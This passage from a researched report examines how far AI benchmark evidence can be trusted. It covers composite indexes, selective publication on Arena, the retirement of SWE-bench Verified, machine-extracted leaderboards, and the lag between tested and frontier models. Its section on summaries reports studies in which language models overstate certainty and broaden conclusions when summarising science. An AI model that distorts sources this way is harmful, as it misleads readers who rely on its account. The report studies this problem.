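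*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) states that evidence settles a decision only if the same action is right for every system with that evidence. The paper calls such evidence complete and writes the condition as D = φ(E), where E is the evidence about a system, D is the right action, and φ is a single rule that holds for every system. A group of systems with identical evidence is called a fiber. Models A and B share an average of 70 but need different safeguards, so their fiber is "mixed" and the average cannot determine which safeguards each model needs.

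Model A and Model B have the same average, so anything calculated from it will also be the same for both. Rescaling the index or choosing a threshold more carefully therefore won't distinguish them. That requires a new measurement or one of the original measurements that were combined into the index.

Taken literally, the condition is very strict, but it is easy to satisfy trivially by describing each system in so much detail that no two share a description. The test therefore has to cover the systems that could have produced the evidence as well as those on the list, and people can disagree about which systems are possible. Mansouri and Arai also give a looser version, which accepts one action for a whole group if that action is never much worse than the best action for any member.

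They tested the idea on two scientific datasets, Tox21 and JARVIS. Tox21 contains laboratory results for chemical compounds. The evidence was a compound's results on seven nuclear receptor tests, and the decision depended on an eighth test, for p53, a protein involved in the response to DNA damage. The simple policy assigned each compound the most common p53 result among known compounds with the same seven results. The cautious rule decided from the seven results only if at least 50 known compounds shared them and all had the same p53 result. Otherwise it sent the compound for the p53 test. JARVIS contains data on materials. The evidence was a prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on its band gap, an electronic property.

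| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions under the simple policy | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions under the cautious rule | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases the cautious rule decided without a new measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Highest price at which a new measurement pays, as a share of the cost of one wrong decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The fall in errors is less impressive than it looks, because in more than 97% of cases the cautious rule involved measuring the very property the decision was about. The remaining cases, which needed no new measurement, are more instructive. The JARVIS trial also showed that the model with the best score can be the wrong one to use. Of the 15 prediction models available, the one with the smallest error on formation energy was never the one the researchers would have chosen for decisions about band gaps.

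These datasets are about chemicals and materials, and their percentages don't measure how often AI benchmarks mislead. A release decision rarely has a single missing measurement that would reveal the right answer. But the condition applies to the invented Tern 4, which exploited 15% of the flaws on one attempt without a debugger. Another model might get the same score on that test, but with a debugger and ten attempts, one of them might reach 20% and the other 80%. The leaderboard would show 15% for both, and only a stronger test would reveal the difference.

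### What indexes are good for

An index is less noisy than the tests it combines. If each of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index had an independent chance error of three points, the firm's weights would reduce the error of the total to about 1.1 points. A buyer who wants a generally able model for no particular task is better off using the total than whichever single benchmark was in the news. The firm acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but maintains that no other single measure is more useful for comparing models.

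Indexes also show long trends that no single benchmark covers, because top models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues present the method behind the ECI, which links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. They use it to forecast capabilities, to estimate how fast algorithms improve, and to look for sudden accelerations, such as those that might follow if AI began to automate its own development. Small errors in each model's score matter little when looking for accelerations, as long as the errors don't change over time.

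A test's scale sometimes changes between versions. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the results of seven systems on two versions of METR's test. If one system's task length was double another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The new version had stretched the scale, so a trend line drawn through results from both would have shown some acceleration caused by the change of test. The size of the stretch is uncertain because the comparison covered only seven systems.

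Screening is probably the best use of an index in safety work. An institute with sixty new models and enough staff to examine five can use a general index to pick the most capable. This method would miss a small model built for biology, so the institute would need a second list for such models. Epoch AI also uses a model's ECI to predict its score on each benchmark. A model that scores 70% on a chemistry test when its predicted score was 40% is worth examining, even if its overall index is ordinary.

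### One measurement counted several times

Averaging reduces chance errors only when the results are independent. Tern 4 succeeded in 18 of 120 attempts, a rate of 15% with a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points either way. The system card, the leaderboard and the article all report this same result. An analyst who mistook them for three separate tests would count 54 successes in 360 attempts. The rate would still be 15%, but the margin would shrink to 3.7 points without any new evidence about the model.

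Results can also depend on each other when nobody has copied anything. Costa collected public evidence of AI progress up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 systems. Of the 71 substantive quantitative findings, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's programme. Sixteen sources appeared at least once. To measure how concentrated the findings were, Costa squared each source's share of them and added up the squares, which gave 0.542. That is about as concentrated as a collection with 1.85 equally represented sources (1 / 0.542).

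METR tested these systems separately, so its 52 findings contain much more information than one test repeated 52 times. But the count overstates how much separate evidence there is. Costa's records include METR results for 26 systems, giving for each the length of task it completes half the time and the length it completes 80% of the time. These two figures per system would account for all 52 findings. The results also share a set of tasks and a scoring procedure. If those tasks happened to suit one way of training models, every result would have the same bias, and adding more METR results would not reveal it.

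Costa doesn't blame METR, whose detailed documentation made the audit possible. The weakness is that no second programme has tested the same systems over the same period with different tasks. The sample was also hand-picked, so the 73.2% describes only this collection.

### Choosing which score to publish

A leaderboard of accurate scores can still mislead if developers choose which scores appear. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method common in sport, to find the ratings that best explain the votes. This method can rank two AI models that were never compared directly, provided that comparisons with other models link them and the published results are a fair sample.

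*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's rankings did not compare models fairly. It examined about two million of the site's contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and published a score for only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

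If a developer tests several variants and keeps the best, the winner's score will on average be too high, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from it anyway. With errors of that size, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

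The paper is less convincing on the size of the effect. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied in *Our Response* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had no connection to Arena's data. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it expected the gain to shrink to nothing as new votes came in after release. Arena also objected that the paper's figure for open-source models left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download, and that the claimed 112% gain from training on Arena data came from a separate 500-question test graded by a language model. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised.

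Arena is right that fresh votes correct for luck, but they still reflect real preferences among voters. A developer that tries 27 variants can find the one whose tone people like best, and that variant will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, and it may be one for somebody choosing a pleasant chatbot. But the other variants' scores stay hidden. The software developer Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not address this, and that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well companies were doing.

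Some of the rules have changed since. Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats a score based on votes from before release as preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive. In 2025 Arena had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes whenever a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. A developer that wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares those results only with them.

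Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. When a model receives no new votes, its rating depends on old contests, in which the opponents and requests may no longer be typical. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

### When should a benchmark be retired?

Benchmarks, like models, become outdated, and they often stay in use because well-known models were once tested on them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) sets out reasons for retiring a benchmark. The table covers the main ones, along with abandonment, which the paper treats separately.

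| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores bunch near the top, so the test no longer separates models | MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test |
| Contamination | Models have seen the questions or answers in training, so scores rise without any gain in ability | Several public benchmarks |
| Wrong labels | The answer key is wrong, so a correct answer can lose marks | Errors in 57% of the virology questions checked in MMLU |
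| Obsolete task | The skill no longer matters or is no longer hard | Unscrambling letters into words, in a test of reasoning |
| Abandoned upkeep | Nobody is left to fix errors or warn users | A research group that runs out of money |

Combined scores and old leaderboards hide unbalanced questions, assumptions that no longer hold, and words whose meanings have shifted. They also give no thresholds for how much error is acceptable. A benchmark with 6% of its answer key wrong may be fine for telling a weak model from a strong one but useless for telling a model that scores 93% from one that scores 95%.

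How much a fault matters also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, so it weakens a claim that the model can do something dangerous. A low score on a contaminated test is, if anything, more reassuring. Wrong labels usually make a model look less able, so a capable model can seem harmless. A saturated test ranks models poorly, but if every new model gets nearly full marks on a sound test of dangerous knowledge, that is still a good reason to assume the next one will have the knowledge too.

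If the faults affect only some of a benchmark's questions, the maintainers can correct or remove those and publish a new version, but if the task is obsolete, they usually have to retire the whole benchmark. In either case, San Joaquin and colleagues want a public notice that explains the reason, the timetable, the alternatives and how to read old results. If the maintainers have disappeared or refuse to act, San Joaquin and colleagues would let a government body or an industry group issue the notice and keep a list of retired benchmarks, with a right of appeal. They suggest that the EU's AI Office do this for tests of dangerous abilities. Upkeep can end suddenly, as it did when Papers with Code, a large collection of leaderboards, closed in 2025.

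Companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models look good. They can also reasonably object that changing tests breaks the comparison with earlier models. Running some of the same models on both tests before dropping the old one addresses this objection, and the extra work is a much smaller drawback than losing the trend.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers at Princeton built SWE-bench, a programming test, from real problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix that passes a set of automatic checks. In 2024, reviewers working with OpenAI found that 38.3% of the samples they examined had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had checks that might unfairly reject a good fix. They threw out 68.3% of the samples, and that August OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned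 set of 500 problems.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. When San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a sample retirement notice for the original SWE-bench in 2025, they named SWE-bench Verified as the replacement.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either models were nearing the limit of their ability or something was wrong with the remaining problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected working fixes. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. It stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

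The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models did badly on them. That is about 82 of roughly 138 problems, or 16% of all 500. If no fix could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already at 80.9%. A model that remembers the original fix can also reproduce details that a faulty check requires but that are missing from the problem description, so the last few points on the benchmark may have reflected memory more than skill.

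OpenAI tracks autonomous programming ability under its Preparedness Framework. Anyone who saw only the slow rise in leaderboard scores could have concluded that this ability was levelling off, when the test was actually running out of problems a model could fairly solve. That conclusion would have been falsely reassuring, and nothing in the leaderboard would have revealed the mistake.

The checks were also too lenient in places. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed passing fixes for 95 of the 500 problems and would have rejected many of them. A good fix could therefore fail and a poor one could pass, and readers can't correct for these errors. The total may look plausible even when it counts the wrong problems as solved.

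Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems because the rest did not work reliably on its machines, so its scores may not cover the same problems as a developer's. In February 2026 it also substantially upgraded the software that connects models to the test, so the listed scores may come from different versions of that software.

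SWE-bench Pro, the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, also didn't stay hard for long. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public problems in eight months. The later score was within a percentage point of the best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI has since examined SWE-bench Pro in a similar way.

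## How far can machine-extracted results and summaries be trusted?

Someone has to copy a score from a paper or system card before a leaderboard can show it. Software built on language models now does some of this copying and also writes summaries that people read instead of the originals. A wrong entry usually looks as tidy as a correct one, so readers need to know how often the software makes mistakes and whether anyone has checked its output.

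### From a paper to a leaderboard

*LAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a leaderboard on any research topic a user requests. The system collects papers, extracts and combines their results, draws up the leaderboard and assesses its quality. Errors can enter at every stage. The table below uses a made-up example in which an outside team has tested a model called Tern 4 and published a paper.

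| Step | What the software should do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the paper | Take the latest version | It takes the first draft, which has scores the team later corrected |
| Read the table | Copy 15%, the result for one attempt | It copies 42% from the next column, which allowed ten attempts |
| Match the names | File the result under the version tested on 3 March | It files the result under the version released on 20 March |
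| Record units and settings | Note that 0.85 is a failure rate | It records a success rate of 85% |
| Write the summary | "Exploited 18 of 120 flaws, with one attempt each and no debugger" | "Struggles to exploit security flaws" |

The search can also turn up a retracted paper, since these still reappear in AI answers.

On *MetaLead* (2026), a hand-made dataset for testing such software, models were good at extracting single items, such as the name of a dataset, but had trouble combining them into correct leaderboard rows. A test that marks each item separately would give full marks to a program that swapped the scores of Tern 3 and Tern 4, because the program still found both models and both numbers. Human annotators don't always agree on the right entry. For one field, the model's architecture, *MetaLead* reports an agreement score of only 23.7 for exact matches and 34.4 for partial ones.

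Inconsistent model names cause a different problem. Reuel and colleagues point out that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. If the software treats these as different models, conflicting results end up in separate records and nobody notices the conflict. If it merges them, it may mix results for a dated version with results for an alias that has since moved to another version.

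### The end and return of Papers with Code

For years, people collected results by hand on Papers with Code, which Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) compares to a Wikipedia of machine-learning research. The site linked papers to their code and had a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, said it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards.

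Meta owned Papers with Code. HyperAI's *Paper With Code Shuts Down* reported that in early July 2025 visitors began to see error messages and garbled dataset descriptions, and that the operators didn't answer users' questions. Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to about 24 or 25 July. The manager who had brought the site into Meta later wrote that it was "super sad" to see Meta abandon its original mission. The old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers, without the leaderboards. An archive of the data survives, but anyone who uses it to find the best current model will get an answer from 2025 or earlier.

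In 2026, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team revived the site at a new address. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards. When he announced the site, he wrote that he was checking the results himself for now. He had started with influential papers that he already knew contained top scores. This keeps the checking manageable, but the site could miss a strong result in an obscure paper. If the agents read papers faster than he can check their results, he will have to slow them down, find help or publish unchecked results.

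### Benchmark descriptions written by software

*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) presents software that writes descriptions of poorly documented benchmarks. It first gathers material from Unitxt (a catalogue of test set-ups) and from the benchmark's Hugging Face page and paper. A language model then fills in fixed sections, such as purpose, methodology and limitations, and another program adds likely risks from a standard list.

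The software then checks the description. A language model splits it into statements that can be checked one at a time, so "500 questions in English and Spanish" might become one statement about the number and another about the languages. For each statement, the software retrieves the most relevant passages from the gathered material, and a tool called FactReasoner scores how well they support it. A score near 1 means strong support, a score near 0 means a contradiction, and a score around 0.5 means the passages are inconclusive. A language model then rewrites the statements with low scores, or a person corrects them.

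This check only compares the description with the gathered material, so if the benchmark's own paper gives the wrong number of questions, that number will pass. A true statement can also pass when it leaves out the main point. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions in Portuguese. A description that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. Hofmann and colleagues don't report how often the finished descriptions are right.

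Other projects can spread these errors. Reuel and colleagues copy the descriptions into Evaluation Cards unchanged, and their completeness score counts a field as filled even if the entry is wrong.

### How accurate is extraction?

Much of the evidence on the accuracy of machine extraction comes from medicine, where researchers writing a systematic review may have to copy dozens of values from every study. In 2025, *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* tested a system that extracts data without human help. With OpenAI's o3 model, the system was 75.3% accurate on five trials of therapy for insomnia, and it extracted text, such as the country of a study, more accurately than numbers. On ten trials from another study, the older GPT-4o model averaged 84.4%, which rose to 96.3% after the researchers adjusted their method. If they made the adjustment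 after seeing the first results, the higher figure probably overstates the system's accuracy.

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*. They gave four models 91 papers on AI for brain imaging, asked for 22 items from each paper, and counted how many answers exactly matched a key that experts had agreed on. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 56.4%, and GPT-5.2 lowest, at 46.5%. Perplexity's Sonar Pro got 52.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 51.3%. The kind of item affected the scores more than the choice of model did.

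| Difficulty | Examples | Exact matches across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Year, type of AI, study design | 88.9–92.9% |
| Medium | Country of the data, type of task, imaging method | 47.0–63.3% |
| High | Sample size, model architecture, main performance result | 2.7–15.5% |

The marking explains some of the low scores. All four models got 0% on the main performance result because they wrote it in a different form from the answer key, not because they had failed to find it. That mismatch would still be a problem for a leaderboard, which can't rank "0.91" against "91%" until someone has made them consistent. The scores might also have been higher if the researchers had turned on the models' extended reasoning and kept the original table layouts instead of supplying plain text. The models differed widely on some items. GPT-5.2 matched the sample size in 4.4% of papers and Gemini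 in 57.1%, probably because a paper may give separate numbers for patients, scans and test cases.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favourable result for papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts in structured extraction and appraisal tasks, and the larger models rarely invented anything. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods, scoring bias and spotting contradictions. In the Tern 4 case, such a model might copy the 15% correctly without detecting that the scoring script had counted 22 crashes as failures.

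People also make mistakes when extracting data. Sulaimanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which extraction by hand took up to 125 minutes per study and errors appeared in up to 67% of meta-analyses. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so current software may do better than the software tested.

Software that extracts most values correctly can still produce many faulty tables. If it gets each value right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 values in a table are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of a flawless table, it would have to get 99.7% of values right. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a program that misreads one column heading may get the whole column wrong. At the same overall accuracy, clustering leaves more tables flawless but puts more errors in the faulty ones.

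### When a second extractor helps

In systematic reviews, two people often extract the same data separately and then settle their disagreements. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of values. If someone then settles every disagreement correctly, at least 99.75% of the final values are right, and about 95% of 20-value tables have no errors. That person has to check only about two values per table.

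Running the same model twice helps much less, because the second run tends to repeat the first run's mistakes. If it repeats four out of five of them, both runs are wrong on 4% of values, and only about 44% of tables have no errors even when someone correctly resolves every disagreement between the runs.

Using two different models should help more. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a literature review, gives an accuracy of about 80% for single models. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on were 94% accurate, and the rate of invented answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25% when the two models were used together.

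But different models can still share errors. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models each extract 48 items per study from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Each model got about 85% of the 384 items fully right. If their errors had been independent, both would have fallen short on about 8 items, but both did on 45 in the paper's results table. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of items, but the table adds up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%.

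In 28 of the 45 cases, both answers were incomplete rather than wrong, for instance when a model gave an average without its range. Some of the other 17 may be due to mistakes in the human answer key. But the two models gave the same response on 342 items, and 27 of those responses were only partly right, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed them. The method is still attractive as a first pass, since it cost $3.22 in total and neither model took more than 36 minutes.

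### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by turning a result about particular patients into a general statement, putting a past-tense finding in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

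Of 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, for four models tested in March 2025.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries in a medical digest, *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, however, and a university press office might exaggerate more. When the researchers repeated some of the tests, the models showed the same tendency,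 so a second summary from the same model is a poor check on the first.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, some of which may have been true. A change of tense matters more for AI models than in medicine, where it can seem a minor fault. The past tense may be the only sign that an AI result comes from a particular time. If a summary changes "Tern 4 exploited 15% of the flaws" to "Tern 4 exploits 15% of such flaws", the result of a test in March appears to describe whatever Tern Labs offers today.

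The reason language models write so many general scientific statements is uncertain. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated such statements more highly than experts or laypeople did, which might explain it.

Newer models have a similar fault. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash, rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed the degree of certainty in 12.5% to 75.3% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Changes were most frequent when the models rewrote findings as news. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for medical sentences. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. A result that passes through a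 summary, an article and a memo could change in the same way.

A language model judged the certainty of the sentences in that study. The researchers found that its judgements matched the average view of 129 people better than a typical person's did. But those people often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction of the results.

The two studies' results also support opposite temperature settings. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0, the least random setting, and recommended low temperatures. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next token, roughly equivalent to temperature 0, changed the certainty more often. The studies measured different faults in mostly different models, so a user would have to test both settings on their own task.

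Large models also still summarize less well than people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries were more faithful and more informative, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's were more coherent. Readers can judge coherence without the original but not faithfulness, so those who haven't read it may think these two models' summaries are more reliable than they are.

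An abstract may itself be overconfident, in which case a faithful summary of it will be too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" had become 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors' use of AI to write abstracts could explain the drop, although the figures don't prove it.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, want AI literature tools to report how much information they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. A link from the summary "struggles to exploit security flaws" to the original row of results would let a reader see in seconds that the debugger was missing.

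### What RAISE asks of users

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have developed guidance called Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis, or RAISE. Its developers posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it into three papers in summer 2025, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. Cochrane and three similar organisations support its aims in their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement holds reviewers responsible for their whole review, including anything that software contributes. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review, and people must oversee its use. If the software makes or suggests judgements, which includes extracting data, reviewers must report its name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations,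 along with evidence that it is suitable.

Flemyng's *Right tool, right job*, a guide Cochrane published in June 2026, advises users to choose a tool by looking at its purpose, the data used to build and test it, its measured performance, its ease of use and its documentation. Reasons to reject a tool include a lack of published testing in a relevant setting and performance claims that come only from the developer. For all tools based on language models, the current advice is to "proceed with mitigations", which means that either people check the output or reviewers test the tool within their own review. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, from another Cochrane group, tells authors not to fully automate any step.

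RAISE does not define how accurate a tool must be. CESAR, a Cochrane project that will try out AI tools on about 15 review updates, has set its own limits. It will drop an extraction tool that finds less than 92% of the relevant data (its sensitivity) or makes major errors in more than 3% of its output. The targets are 97% sensitivity and 2% of output with major errors.

RAISE is for people who write evidence reviews, so it does not cover a policy analyst who asks a chatbot about Tern 4. But the analyst could follow its reporting rule with one sentence in the memo that names the chatbot, its version, the date and the figures she checked against the original.

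Finding no errors in a small sample gives limited assurance. If an analyst checks 60 values at random from a large database and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). As a rule of thumb, after n checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so it takes about 300 error-free checks to rule out a rate above 1%.

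The sample also has to include the difficult items. In the study by Sulaimanov and colleagues, every model got the publication year right in at least 98.9% of papers. But when asked how a paper had defined a correct answer, no model matched the answer key in more than 9.9% of papers. A reviewer who checked sixty publication years and found them all correct would therefore learn almost nothing about the rest of the database. If a decision depends on one number, someone has to look it up in the original.

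## How quickly do findings about AI models go out of date?

A correctly copied number can still mislead a decision-maker if the model behind it has since changed. Research papers are often out of date in this way on the day they appear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes a paper published three days after acceptance in which the newest model was already about 287 days old.

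### Three kinds of distance

Iacono separates three kinds of distance between a published result and the present. Calendar distance is elapsed time, which the audit counts from a model's release to the paper's publication. Generational distance is the number and size of releases since the test. System distance covers changes around the model, such as new tools, a search function, more time to reason, or routing to another model.

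When the analyst in the invented case wrote her memo about Tern 4 in November, the test was eight months old. Since the test, Tern Labs had also updated the model twice and given its users a debugger. The debugger may well have mattered most, and it could have made the model more dangerous as soon as users got it. Elapsed time is the easiest of these differences to measure, because it takes only two dates, but it would not have shown the debugger's effect.

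Developers can update a system without announcing it or renaming the model, which can widen the gap between the system that was tested and the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall found that governance rules mostly concern the model itself, although many of the changes are made to the system around it. A developer's chatbot and its programming interface can also become different enough that test results for one no longer apply to the other.

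### Why claims go stale rather than papers

Claim currency is the extent to which a conclusion still has support after things change. It belongs to a claim rather than a whole paper, because the same paper could report one experiment in two sentences, only one of which goes out of date. In Iacono's example, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if the test was sound, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may be false within months.

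A paper on Tern 4 might report that the model exploited 18 of 120 flaws, that it ranked below three rivals, and that it usually failed because it lost track of what was in memory. The count is a historical fact, but the ranking could change with the next release from any of the four companies. The explanation for the failures might hold for several generations of models, or giving the model a debugger might make it irrelevant. A reader who discarded the paper after a year would lose the count and the explanation along with the ranking.

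### How far academic research trails the best models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task. Most of these papers were in medicine or in a mixed group outside the five fields of interest (medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning).

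Gringras and Salahshoor measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. If the best model tested scored 126 when the best available model scored 137, the gap was 11 points. Most papers don't state when the test took place, so they assumed it was 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

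Across the 12,668 scored papers, the median gap between the models tested and the best model available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model available. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year while the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers improved at roughly two-thirds of that pace.

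The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date:

| Assumed test date | Papers | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only papers that state the date | 746 | 3.52 |

The first three rows also use the stated date where there is one. The small gap in the last row suggests that many researchers pick a fairly good model and then fall behind while they write and wait for reviewers. But papers that state a date may be unusual. In the full texts that the software could read, 28% of medical papers and 5% of programming papers gave one. The first row is the most relevant to somebody reading a paper on the day it comes out, because it compares the tested model with the best one available that day.

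Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The software classified the best model in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 named such a model explicitly. Most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT", which the software treated as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model from the paper's date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

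An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of the papers that tested such models, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether the mode was on. Of those papers whose full text was readable, 21.2% stated it somewhere. A policymaker who reads only an abstract saying that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" can't tell whether the researchers tested the best system of the day or a cheap one with its reasoning switched off.

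Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the tests on newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would no longer hold. They found no clear difference in model strength between papers with discouraging results and papers with encouraging ones. A paper on an older model may also describe what people use if they can't afford the newest one. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the analysis with affordable models as the standard, but lacked the historical prices.

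The audit has other weaknesses. Its keyword search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas checked. Two people who coded a sample by hand agreed too rarely on the main model, and under the registered plan the work should have stopped until the problem was fixed. The direction of the result is still convincing, because it held for every assumed date and on two other capability scales.

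This lag is much shorter for developers' own safety tests at release, because a system card normally covers the company's newest model. The lag matters more for outside research, which is often the only evidence that the developer didn't produce.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test AI models. Asterisks mark the three items they consider essential.

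| Part | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version*; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Comparison | Why they chose this size of model; the kind of capability they claim to measure*; any human or other baseline |
| Set-up | Reasoning mode, on or off*; reasoning effort; tools and search; supporting software; wording of prompts |
| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

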